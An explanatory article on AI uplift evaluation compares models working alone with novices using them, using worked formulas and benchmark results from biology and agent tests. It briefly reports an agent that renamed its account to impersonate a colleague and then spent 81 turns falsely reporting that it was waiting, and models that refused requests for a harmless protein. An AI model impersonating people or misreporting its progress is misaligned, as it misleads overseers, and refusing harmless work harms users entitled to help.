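# AI that does a technical task alone and AI that helps a person do it: how a novice in the loop changes measured uplift

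## What it means for a model to do a task or to help a person do it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a technical task alone or help a person do it. Evaluators test the first by giving the model the whole task and grading its output. They test the second by giving the model to people, often people with little training in the field, and grading what they produce with its help. Companies, governments and research institutes run both kinds of test, especially in biology and computer security, where they want to know whether AI makes serious misuse easier. The results often differ, and the same model can look dangerous in one test and harmless in the other.

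### One script, made in two ways

One harmless technical task is to clean a file of daily temperatures from a school's rooftop weather station and plot the average for each month. A teacher who cannot program wants a script that does this. Some of the dates in the file put the day first and others the month, and the station recorded −999 on any day when its sensor failed.

Suppose the teacher uses an agent, which is a model that can take actions, such as running code or searching, and act on the results without a person at each step. The teacher states the goal in one sentence and points the agent to the file. The agent opens the file and gets the context directly, including the mixed dates and the −999s. It writes a script, runs it, reads the error message, changes a line and checks the plot against the data. It chooses each action itself until it returns a finished script.

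Now suppose the teacher has only a chat window. The goal again comes from the teacher, but the model cannot see the file, so its only context is what the teacher thinks to mention. The teacher has never cleaned a data file and will probably not mention the date formats or the −999s, having no reason to think they matter. The model returns a draft. The teacher runs it, gets an error and pastes the error back, so the computer has done the checking and the teacher has passed on the result. The model suggests the next action, which the teacher must carry out correctly. On the third try a plot appears, but it shows a January average of 60 degrees below zero because the −999s were counted as temperatures.

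The script produces that plot without an error message, so the teacher has to do the last check, whether the answer makes sense. In this case the teacher will surely notice the problem and tell the model, which can then fix the script in a turn or two. If the plot had shown a less familiar quantity than temperature, a novice might have accepted it and stopped.

### The range between the two

Most real use falls between these cases. In every row of the table below, the person supplies the goal. The model takes over more of the other three contributions further down the table.

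| Way of working | Context | Check | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Person | Person | Person |
| Drafting | Person describes it | Person | Person, starting from the model's draft |
| Debugging in turns | Person pastes it in | Computer and person | Model proposes, person carries out |
| Agent under supervision | Agent gathers it | Agent, then person | Agent, with the person's approval |
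| Agent alone | Agent gathers it | Agent | Agent |

Engineers drew up scales of this kind long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The operator plans the work and asks the agent for search terms or a summary. The collaborator edits the agent's plan and divides the tasks with it. The consultant comments on work that the agent leads, but cannot take it over. The agent contacts the approver only when it needs a password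 or a signature. The observer can read a log and press an off-switch.

The model, its tools and the computer stay the same throughout that example. The product's designer therefore chooses how much a user does, separately from how capable the model is, and you can't tell from a high score on a test of the model alone which of these roles its users will have. The meaning of the labels also varies between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, and in one of them the "consultant" is the AI, which waits for a human to call on it, while for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human.

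"Human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a supervisor who approves an agent's actions before it takes them, sometimes with little scrutiny. The Decoder reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. The phrase can also mean a user who needs the model's help with a task. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) uses it in this second sense, and argues that models often give better information when a person tailors the prompts, corrects mistakes and follows up. Below, "human in the loop" always means this user.

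Delegation and collaboration are both common in practice. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's records of Claude.ai conversations, people collaborated with the model in 52 percent of cases and delegated the task in 45 percent. A few months earlier, delegation was more common than collaboration.

### Uplift, and the gap to the model alone

*Uplift* is how much better people do with the AI than similar people do without it. Researchers give it as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice matters when people start from a low level. A rise from 1 point to 4 and a rise from 10 to 40 are both fourfold, but the first is only three points. Uplift can also be zero or negative, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift studies, calls the usual name "human uplift study" a misnomer.

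Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance. The same paper offers a useful template for claims about uplift, which specifies the population, the task, the AI, the size of the change that access to the AI caused, the alternative it was compared with, and the period. Claims that don't fit this template usually go beyond their evidence.

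The alternative comes from a *control group*, people who do the same task without the AI, usually with ordinary internet access. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers assign people to the groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the AI. But "without the AI" is not a fixed condition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, cites Anthropic's attempt to fix it at "2023 level online resources", and warns that search engines now mix AI output into their results. Members of a control group can also use a chatbot at home. Either kind of exposure to AI would tend to improve the control group's results and so shrink the measured uplift. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that the effect is "always relative to something", since programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants.

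The *model-alone score* is the result when the model does the task without a person's help. It depends on *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools and follow-up to get the best performance the model is capable of. The *assisted score* is the result when a person does the task with the model's help. The *gap to the model alone* is the model-alone score minus the assisted score, and it is positive when the person with the model does worse than the model alone. *Human-AI synergy* occurs when the person and model together do better than either does alone, which makes the gap negative.

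Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Three groups of novices attempt the same task, marked out of 100, with the same model:

| | Control group | Assisted score | Model-alone score | Uplift | Gap to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Group B | 10 | 12 | 80 | 2 | 68 |
| Group C | 10 | 85 | 80 | 75 | −5 |

Group A has a large uplift and a large gap at once. Its members did four times as well as their controls, and they still left more than half of the model's advantage unused. There is no contradiction in this, because uplift and gap are two parts of one quantity:

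(assisted − control) + (model alone − assisted) = model alone − control

The right-hand side is 70 points in all three groups. An evaluator who knows only that the model scores 80 and unaided novices score 10 cannot tell which group real users will resemble. An evaluator who knows only that the uplift is 30 points also cannot tell how much more the model could have contributed.

The sum works only if all the scores come from the same tasks, marked in the same way, and often they don't. A model may answer a question in one pass while the people in the trial have hours and several models to consult. Physical work is even harder to compare, because a language model can't do it alone and its score on written questions about laboratory work is only a proxy for doing that work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "real uplift", in what people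 can do at the bench, from uplift in what they know.

### Why risk assessors care about novices

Most people lack expertise in any given field. If 1,000 people in a population of a million are trained for a difficult task, and half of them would succeed at it unaided, then 500 people can do it. An assistant that raises the trained group's success rate from 50 to 60 percent adds 100 capable people, while one that raises everyone else's from zero to one in a thousand adds 999 and roughly triples the total.

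A threat requires intent as well as capability, and hardly anyone who could do a dangerous thing would want to. But the more people are able to do it, the likelier it is that one of them wants to. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, are concerned that more people could now reach enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse of biology. A rise from nothing to one in a thousand people is also hard to measure. Half of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had about 110 participants or fewer, which is too few to detect it.

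Studies define a novice differently. Zhang and colleagues define one as a person with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and their participants included philosophy graduates as well as people with science backgrounds who could program. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assumes "some, albeit minimal" technical education. OpenAI recruited students who had taken at least one university course in biology, and acknowledged that they turned out more experienced than it had intended. Skill with AI is separate from technical experience. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used a chatbot may show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice.

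Novices are only part of the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their lack of expertise and by the physical work. States and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start with more capability, but a modest improvement in that capability could matter more. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

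Tests of agents are also relevant to novices, because if an agent can do the skilled part of a job, the person needs only to ask for it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents on specialised biological tools and found that the agents could manage the initial interactions, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Feng and colleagues argue that if an agent stops for permission and the user can get it to finish the task with a simple approval, the risk is much the same as if the agent had worked alone.

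### Which score measures the risk?

One way to define a model's help is as uplift, the improvement it offers over existing resources. OpenAI made it a design principle in 2024 that evaluators should measure risk this way, and the reasoning seems right, though incomplete. If a model only repeats what a novice would have found with a search engine, it has added little danger, however expert its answers look.

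But uplift depends on the people in the trial as well as on the model. A post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes trials of this kind as measuring a model's maximum capability in combination with the participants' ability to use it. Participants may be slow to learn, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make the model more useful. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Readers of such studies tend to confuse the two. A trial measures current use, but decisions about releasing a model often depend on how well people could use it later. The model-alone score seems more informative for those decisions because it suggests what practised users might one day get out of the model.

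A model's score when working alone is an imperfect sign of how well novices could do with its help. Novices may never match the model, particularly where the work is physical. They may also do better than the model alone, since a person can supply context and corrections that it lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had their help. In usage data from Anthropic, however, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours when requests came through its programming interface, and on tasks of about 19 hours in the chat product, where users can break up the work and correct Claude along the way. This comparison is rough, because the tasks were not a fixed set and people may bring to a chat the work they expect to go well.

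Seth Donoughe wrote *When AI outgrows our best scientists* as he stepped down as head of AI at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. He argues that controlled uplift studies will overestimate performance in some ways and "badly underestimate it in others", and that measuring the model alone can also mislead. If he is right, evaluators cannot treat either score as the measure of risk until they know why the two differ. The gap may close with practice if people have not yet learned to use the model, but it could last much longer if the task needs manual work, or judgement that the user lacks.

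## Why a person in the loop can lower or raise the result

OpenAI argued that language models often do better with a person to guide and correct them, and made this the first design principle of its 2024 trial on biological threats. On this view, a test that puts a fixed list of questions to the model alone understates what a person could get from it. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their own trial, in which the models scored high alone. They concluded that the novices were not getting the best the models could offer.

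The two positions partly overlap. OpenAI's second principle was that a thorough test must elicit everything a model can do, so it trained its participants to ask for step-by-step work and supporting evidence, and warned them about invented facts. That training would have been pointless if people did these things anyway. Even with it, the trial found only a small uplift, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found one benchmark on which novices with AI clearly beat the best model alone, the short-answer test Humanity's Last Exam. This supports OpenAI's view less than it seems to, because a few participants found exam questions posted online, and the participants had the internet and plenty of time while the models had neither.

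Which claim holds in a given case depends on what the person does well and badly, and some simple arithmetic helps to show how.

### One request and one retry

Consider a person who needs one correct answer from a model and then has to act on it. The following is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It uses four probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| q | the person asks the right thing, with the context the model needs |
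| a | the model answers correctly when asked the right thing |
| d | the person spots a wrong answer |
| u | the person acts correctly on a right answer |

If a badly put question always gets a wrong answer, the first attempt succeeds with probability c = qa. When it fails, the person notices with probability d and tries once more, with the same chance c. The person must then use the answer correctly, so

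assisted success = u[c + (1 − c)dc]

The model alone gets the full question from the evaluator, so its score is simply a.

In one example, a strong model helps a novice, with a = 0.9, q = 0.7, d = 0.3 and u = 0.8. The first attempt gives a right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the retry adds 0.37 × 0.3 × 0.63, or about 0.07. The novice therefore gets a right answer about 70 percent of the time and uses it correctly in 80 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.9 for the model alone.

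With a weak model and an expert, a is 0.4, q is 0.95, d is 0.8 and u is 0.95. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.38, but the retry adds 0.19 because there are many mistakes to catch and the expert catches most of them. Assisted success is 0.54, compared with 0.4 for the model alone.

These two cases change the model and the person at the same time. Crossing them separates the two effects:

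| | Weak model (0.40 alone) | Strong model (0.90 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Expert | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The novice does worse than either model would alone. The expert adds 14 points to the weak model and almost nothing to the strong one. Dividing assisted success by a gives the reason:

assisted ÷ alone = uq[1 + d(1 − qa)]

The factor uq accounts for what is lost on the way into the model and on the way out, and it can't exceed 1. The bracket accounts for what checking recovers, and it shrinks as the model improves, because a better model makes fewer mistakes. The expert loses about 10 percent through uq, and gains 50 percent from checking the weak model but only 12 percent from checking the strong one. Even this expert lowers the score once a passes roughly 0.91. The novice loses 44 percent through uq and can never gain more than 30 percent from checking, so no model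 would do better with this novice than alone.

Training can change these numbers. If the novice with the strong model learned to ask questions as well as the expert, success would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Matching the expert at spotting errors would raise it only to 0.65, and matching the expert at acting on answers would raise it only to 0.66. Most experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that when a study is meant to find the most a model can do, participants should have AI training or already know the tools.

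### Evidence for the four probabilities

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that a person in the loop can both lower and raise the result. People recruited online answered 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark by chatting with either a strong model (GPT-4o) or a much weaker one (Llama-3.1-8b). The models also answered the full questions without a user. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. With the weaker model, adding a person caused no drop. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that users' messages were more ambiguous than the full questions, but users sometimes recognised the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them.

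In *ChatBench*, the two models were 25 points apart when working alone and less than 10 points apart with users. The novice in the table above also narrows the difference between the models, from 50 points to 29. The narrowing was proportionally greater in *ChatBench*, perhaps because users could answer some of the questions themselves, which the formula doesn't account for.

In the same conversation, a person can lower the result both when describing the problem to the model and when using its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) reports a medical trial in which members of the public often left out information the model needed, and then did not always include its correct suggestions in their final answers.

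As for d, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 percent of the AI's failures. Some of those users must have noticed and left, so the share of failures that went unnoticed is probably lower. A related analysis of 27,000 conversations, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), found that people less fluent with AI more often ended a conversation that seemed successful but had failed. Fluent users had more failures overall, partly because they attempted harder things, but they tended to notice them and sometimes recovered.

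Both q and d probably depend on knowledge of the subject and fluency with AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while a trained researcher would do both. This fits OpenAI's observation, from a small sample of conversations, that experts asked more detailed questions than students did.

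### When an agent checks its own work

The expert improved on the weak model mainly by catching its mistakes. An agent that can run its code and read the error messages may catch many of those mistakes itself. If the weak model, working as an agent, spots 80 percent of its own errors and retries once, it succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.59. That is higher than the 0.54 it reached with the expert's help, because the agent avoids the losses that occur when a person asks the model for help and acts on its answers.

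An agent may also reduce what a novice loses when asking the model for help and acting on its answers, as it would for the teacher with the weather-station file. A trial in which novices use a chat window could therefore understate what they would achieve with an agent built on the same model, at least for work on a computer. At a laboratory bench, u still depends on how well the novice does the physical work.

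The figure of 0.59 rests on two generous assumptions. One is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that failed for lack of knowledge will probably fail again. The other is that the agent uses the evidence available to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72 percent of these runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

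They also describe an earlier run, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A novice who knew no programming could have corrected this mistake.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their percentages don't measure how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed. They also relied on an AI model for the annotation. But if the evidence of an error is usually in the record, a separate reader, either a person or another model, could help a lot. Wang and colleagues count independent judges among the controls that would have covered most of the errors.

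### Tasks with many steps

Most technical tasks require getting several steps right. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the steps' chances of success. For ten steps, that is about 0.35 if each has a 0.9 chance of success, and about 0.60 if each has a 0.95 chance. If nobody can do one of the steps, the chance of completing the task is zero.

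*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around and asks how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate s. With accuracy p at every step and no correction of mistakes, the answer is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A task with a success rate of 50 percent can have between six and seven steps if the accuracy per step is 0.9, about 13 if it is 0.95, and about 69 if it is 0.99. A small gain in accuracy therefore matters most when the steps are already reliable. If somebody catches half of the failed steps and redoes them once, the probability of completing ten steps at 0.9 rises from 0.35 to 0.57.

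The same help from an AI can produce a large or negligible uplift on a whole task, because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose an AI raises a novice's chance of success from 90 to 95 percent on each of ten steps. The uplift on the whole task is 25 percentage points. If one step is instead manual work that the novice gets right one time in ten, with or without the AI, and the AI helps just as much with the other nine, success on the whole task rises only from 3.9 to 6.3 percent. A trial with a hundred people would almost certainly fail to detect that uplift of 2.4 points.

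Measured uplift depends partly on how a study scores the task. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category. Hong and colleagues recorded intermediate steps as well as completion, and found that novices with AI tended to get further but were not significantly more likely to finish.

It is uncertain how far real tasks behave like chains of independent steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on one suite of research-engineering tasks fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord leaves open whether this holds for other kinds of task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy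 does not stay constant over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that has not been confirmed as a law, and finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. The failures Wang and colleagues reported fit this pattern, since the typical error occurred in the first fifth of the run and affected the rest. A novice who misunderstands the goal at the start could spoil ten steps in the same way, and one good correction could prevent that.

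### When to defer to the model

A person can go wrong through *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it does worse than the person would have done, or *under-reliance*, which means failing to use it when it does better. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies on an AI by rejecting its accurate diagnosis. A programmer who accepts code with a security flaw, despite knowing enough to act differently, is over-reliant in the terms of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). That paper lists frictionless interfaces and models' unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty among the causes of over-reliance.

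To measure reliance, researchers commonly record a person's own answer, show the AI's advice, and see whether the person switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. It counts over-reliance only when a person who was right at first switches to the AI's wrong answer, so by this definition a novice who had no idea of the answer cannot over-rely. Such a novice loses little by following bad advice, because they would have failed anyway, but loses a lot by ignoring good advice from a strong model.

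A second small formula shows how much depends on telling good advice from bad. Let a person be right in a share h of cases and the AI in a share a, and let the person follow the AI in a share f of cases, chosen without any sense of which of them is right. The combined accuracy is

fa + (1 − f)h

If a person follows the AI in a random share of cases and their own judgement in the rest, their expected score always lies between the AI's score alone and their own. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a judgement task on which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. Following the AI in a random 78 percent of cases would have given the same 69 percent. To do better than both, people must keep their own answer specifically where the AI is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as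 the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who can't do this would do best to always follow the more accurate of the two, whether that is the AI or their own judgement.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis, mainly of older AI systems, which found that a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that combinations with generative AI still do worse on average than the better partner alone.

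Novices with strong models may do better if they defer to the model more than they do now. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference went with better scores, and that 83 percent of their participants with AI had tried to verify its output. The link between deference and scores may not be causal, since people may defer most when an answer is obviously good. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help passed up correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped, and were misled by wrong advice in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right. Strong teams relied on the AI too little, and weak teams relied on it too much.

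In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar split among eight machine-learning novices debugging a script with ChatGPT. Participants who asked open questions and followed along over-relied on it more, while those who directed the work under-relied on it more and generally did better. Participants in either group could also ask for the wrong thing, and deferring to the model does not correct that mistake. One participant, for example, mistakenly asked for code to rescale the data, which this type of program did not need, and ChatGPT supplied it.

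The choice of whether to involve a person can also be made case by case. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used radiologists' readings to test a rule that chose between the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the two together for each scan. When the radiologist's time was assumed to cost nothing, the rule scored 0.025 higher than using the best of the three options for every scan, on a scale where a perfect diagnosis scores 1. As the assumed cost of that time rose, the rule came to use the AI alone.

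### What the formula leaves out

The first formula does not account for how well the person would do alone. An expert who would succeed 60 percent of the time alone but 54 percent with the weak model has gained nothing from it. The gap is still negative because the pair beats the model alone, but there is no human-AI synergy.

It also treats q, d and u as fixed, although all of them can change with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the blood clots in the lung that an AI flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year, though some still rejected half. The fall could reflect better judgement or habit. Practice did not clearly help the laboratory novices studied by Hong and colleagues, who had four hours of training and eight weeks with the models. Those who used the models more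 heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where the comparison was possible, and participants' belief that the AI was helping declined between the second week and the eighth. How people respond to errors may matter more than how long they have used AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that users' results varied with how they chose to recover from errors.

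Comparing answers from several models might raise d even for a user who knows little about the subject. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared models' answers. When the models disagree, the user at least has a reason to doubt the answers, but agreement can mislead if the models share the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams gave up correct answers of their own more than 10 percent of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

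Finally, the formula assumes that the model working alone has a complete question to answer. Evaluators write one for a benchmark, but in ordinary work the user may leave part of the goal unstated. For example, the weather station's file doesn't show whether the teacher wants the plot for eight-year-olds or for the school's annual report, or whether the plot should include a month with 20 missing days. An agent can ask, but only the teacher can answer, so an evaluator who puts those answers in the prompt has done part of the task that the teacher would otherwise do.

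## Tests of AI agents working alone

It is hard to write a task that a model can do without a user. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 biological data-analysis problems in OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro*. In response to their findings, the developers changed instructions and data, and redesigned problems that didn't supply enough information to determine the right answer. People who give an agent an ordinary task don't have outside experts to check it for these flaws.

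### What goes into a score

Besides the task, evaluators choose the model's tools, its time or computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring method. These choices can greatly change the same model's results.

Evaluators call the software that connects a model to its tools a *harness*. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments with the test's standard harness, and 99.9 percent with a proprietary one. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports a similar effect on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. One of Meta's models scored 56 percent in one software environment and 38.1 percent in another. The choice of model usually affected scores more than the software environment did, but the environment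 mattered more for the stronger models. A novice will use whatever harness comes with the product, which may be better or worse than the evaluator's.

The effect of giving agents more time is less clear. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and no time limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours and did best. Because these are different models, we can't tell from the comparison how much extra time would help either one.

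The number of attempts matters in a way that some arithmetic makes clear. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every attempt succeeds = pᵏ

If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one success and a 0.2 percent chance of all succeeding. An evaluator with an answer key can pick out a successful attempt, but a novice who cannot tell which answers are right still has only a 30 percent chance of picking a correct one.

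The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports results from BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic benchmark in which Claude made five attempts at each of 99 questions about real datasets, with analysis software and database access. On the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, Claude nearly always got all five attempts right or all five wrong, so trying again added little. On the 23 that no expert had solved, the model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 30 percent of the time, typically in one or two attempts out of five. Extra attempts therefore helped most on the questions where a user would find it hardest to recognise the right answer.

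BioMysteryBench grades only the final answer, which is easy to check. For longer work, experts usually write a list of criteria and give partial credit, so a score of 60 percent does not necessarily mean that the model finished 60 percent of the tasks. The experts can also be wrong. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems whose creators first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. After consulting other experts, they found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. After they corrected those solutions, Astra's score was 49 out of 50.

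### Written questions and agent tasks

The simplest model-alone test is a set of questions that the model answers without taking any actions. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biological benchmarks consist of narrow knowledge questions, while real research is often ambiguous. They offer 750 expert-written tasks as a more realistic set. Good questions can require a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces 99 problems based on published drug research. In most of them, the model gets what the researchers knew at some point in a project. In one, for example, it has to predict how three compounds will behave in later experiments. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3 percent of the available credit, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2 percent.

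In an agent test, the model can also act and correct itself. *BixBench3* (2026) requires agents to repeat the analysis of 20 published biology studies from the raw data, which average 67 gigabytes per study. The agents must produce 138 separate results, 38 of which are at least three analysis steps away from the raw data, so an early mistake can spoil several of them. *BIABench* (2026) tests the analysis of microscope images and scores both the process and the outcome. Each of its 16 tasks comes with two versions of the instructions, one brief and one detailed. The difference between an agent's scores with the two versions would suggest how much it depends on a user who knows what to specify.

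OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks from wet labs, which are laboratories for physical work with biological material. With help from Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments. The agent has to interpret raw images and instrument readings, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7 percent of the credit at a setting that allows extra reasoning, compared with 43.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

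OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies, counted empty spots as colonies and gave a total about 12 percent too high. A novice would have little reason to question either answer, since neither would look wrong to them.

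Agents do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks built from laboratory records, each stopping at the point where the original scientists made a decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 40 percent of the criteria. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47 percent for criteria about identifying something, but 21 percent for those about choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the grading counts the laboratory's own decision as the right one, and another choice might have worked as well. Gamow Labs, which published the study, also sells data for training models on this kind of task.

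GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on difficult physics calculations, 67 percent on reading routine laboratory data and 41 percent on planning the next step. The scoring methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a risk assessor who saw only the physics score would greatly overestimate the model's ability in a laboratory.

### RAND's studies of agents and biological software

Lee and colleagues used both kinds of test in their study of agents and specialised biological tools. They wrote 61 questions about which tool suits a given job, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and ran everything three times on seven models. Many models scored near 80 percent when asked which tool performs a certain function. All of them did worse on a separate set where they were given a design goal and had to work out what kind of tool they needed. Refusals caused some of the drop, but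 models that answered nearly every question also did worse.

The researchers then had agents operate two of the tools. The agents could do this, but most could not do it every time. When they failed, it was often because they mishandled data or had trouble working unsupervised. Lee and colleagues scored whether each agent followed a sensible procedure, but they did not examine whether its designs would work and did no physical experiments.

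They also varied how much biological detail the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped only sometimes, and in one of the cases many models did worse with it. The researchers think this is because the extra detail had nothing to do with what was going wrong. These instructions imitate only what a knowledgeable user would write at the start. Such a user could also step in when the agent got stuck, which the test didn't allow, so the results don't show that a user's knowledge of biology hardly matters.

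In another RAND study, agents designed DNA for a machine that makes short pieces of it. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, says that models released before GPT-5 consistently missed a necessary step. The omission would have made the result fail in the laboratory, though a few lines of code would have fixed it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably got the step right. An expert using an older model could have fixed the omission in minutes, while a novice probably wouldn't have noticed it. The newer models remove this particular difference between the two users.

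In the study's one physical check, people in a laboratory made one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein, following the agent's written procedure with minor changes, and the bacteria that carried it glowed green. Four of the models refused every request that involved influenza, and two of them also refused about half of the requests for the harmless protein. Evaluators who count refusals as failures measure a model's safeguards together with its ability, and should report the two separately.

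### Automated laboratories and the people in them

A model can be tested alone on a physical task only if robots do the handling, and some laboratories now have such robots. A group led by four universities connected seven models to two automated laboratories, in Sydney and Singapore, for a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam. DeepTech reports that the models ran 4,079 real experiments. The group chose chemistry that was cheap, quick and easy to repeat, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour. Most tasks allowed 12 rounds of experiments.

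The models did much better in simulation than in the laboratory. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for finding good mixtures in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. On the hardest mixing task, none of 54 runs met the strict target. In 20 runs, the equipment developed a hidden error in how it measured out liquid, and the models got back to the target in 12 of them. Claude once retested an old mixture, got a different result and concluded that something had changed, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi saw a similar inconsistency and attributed it to noise.

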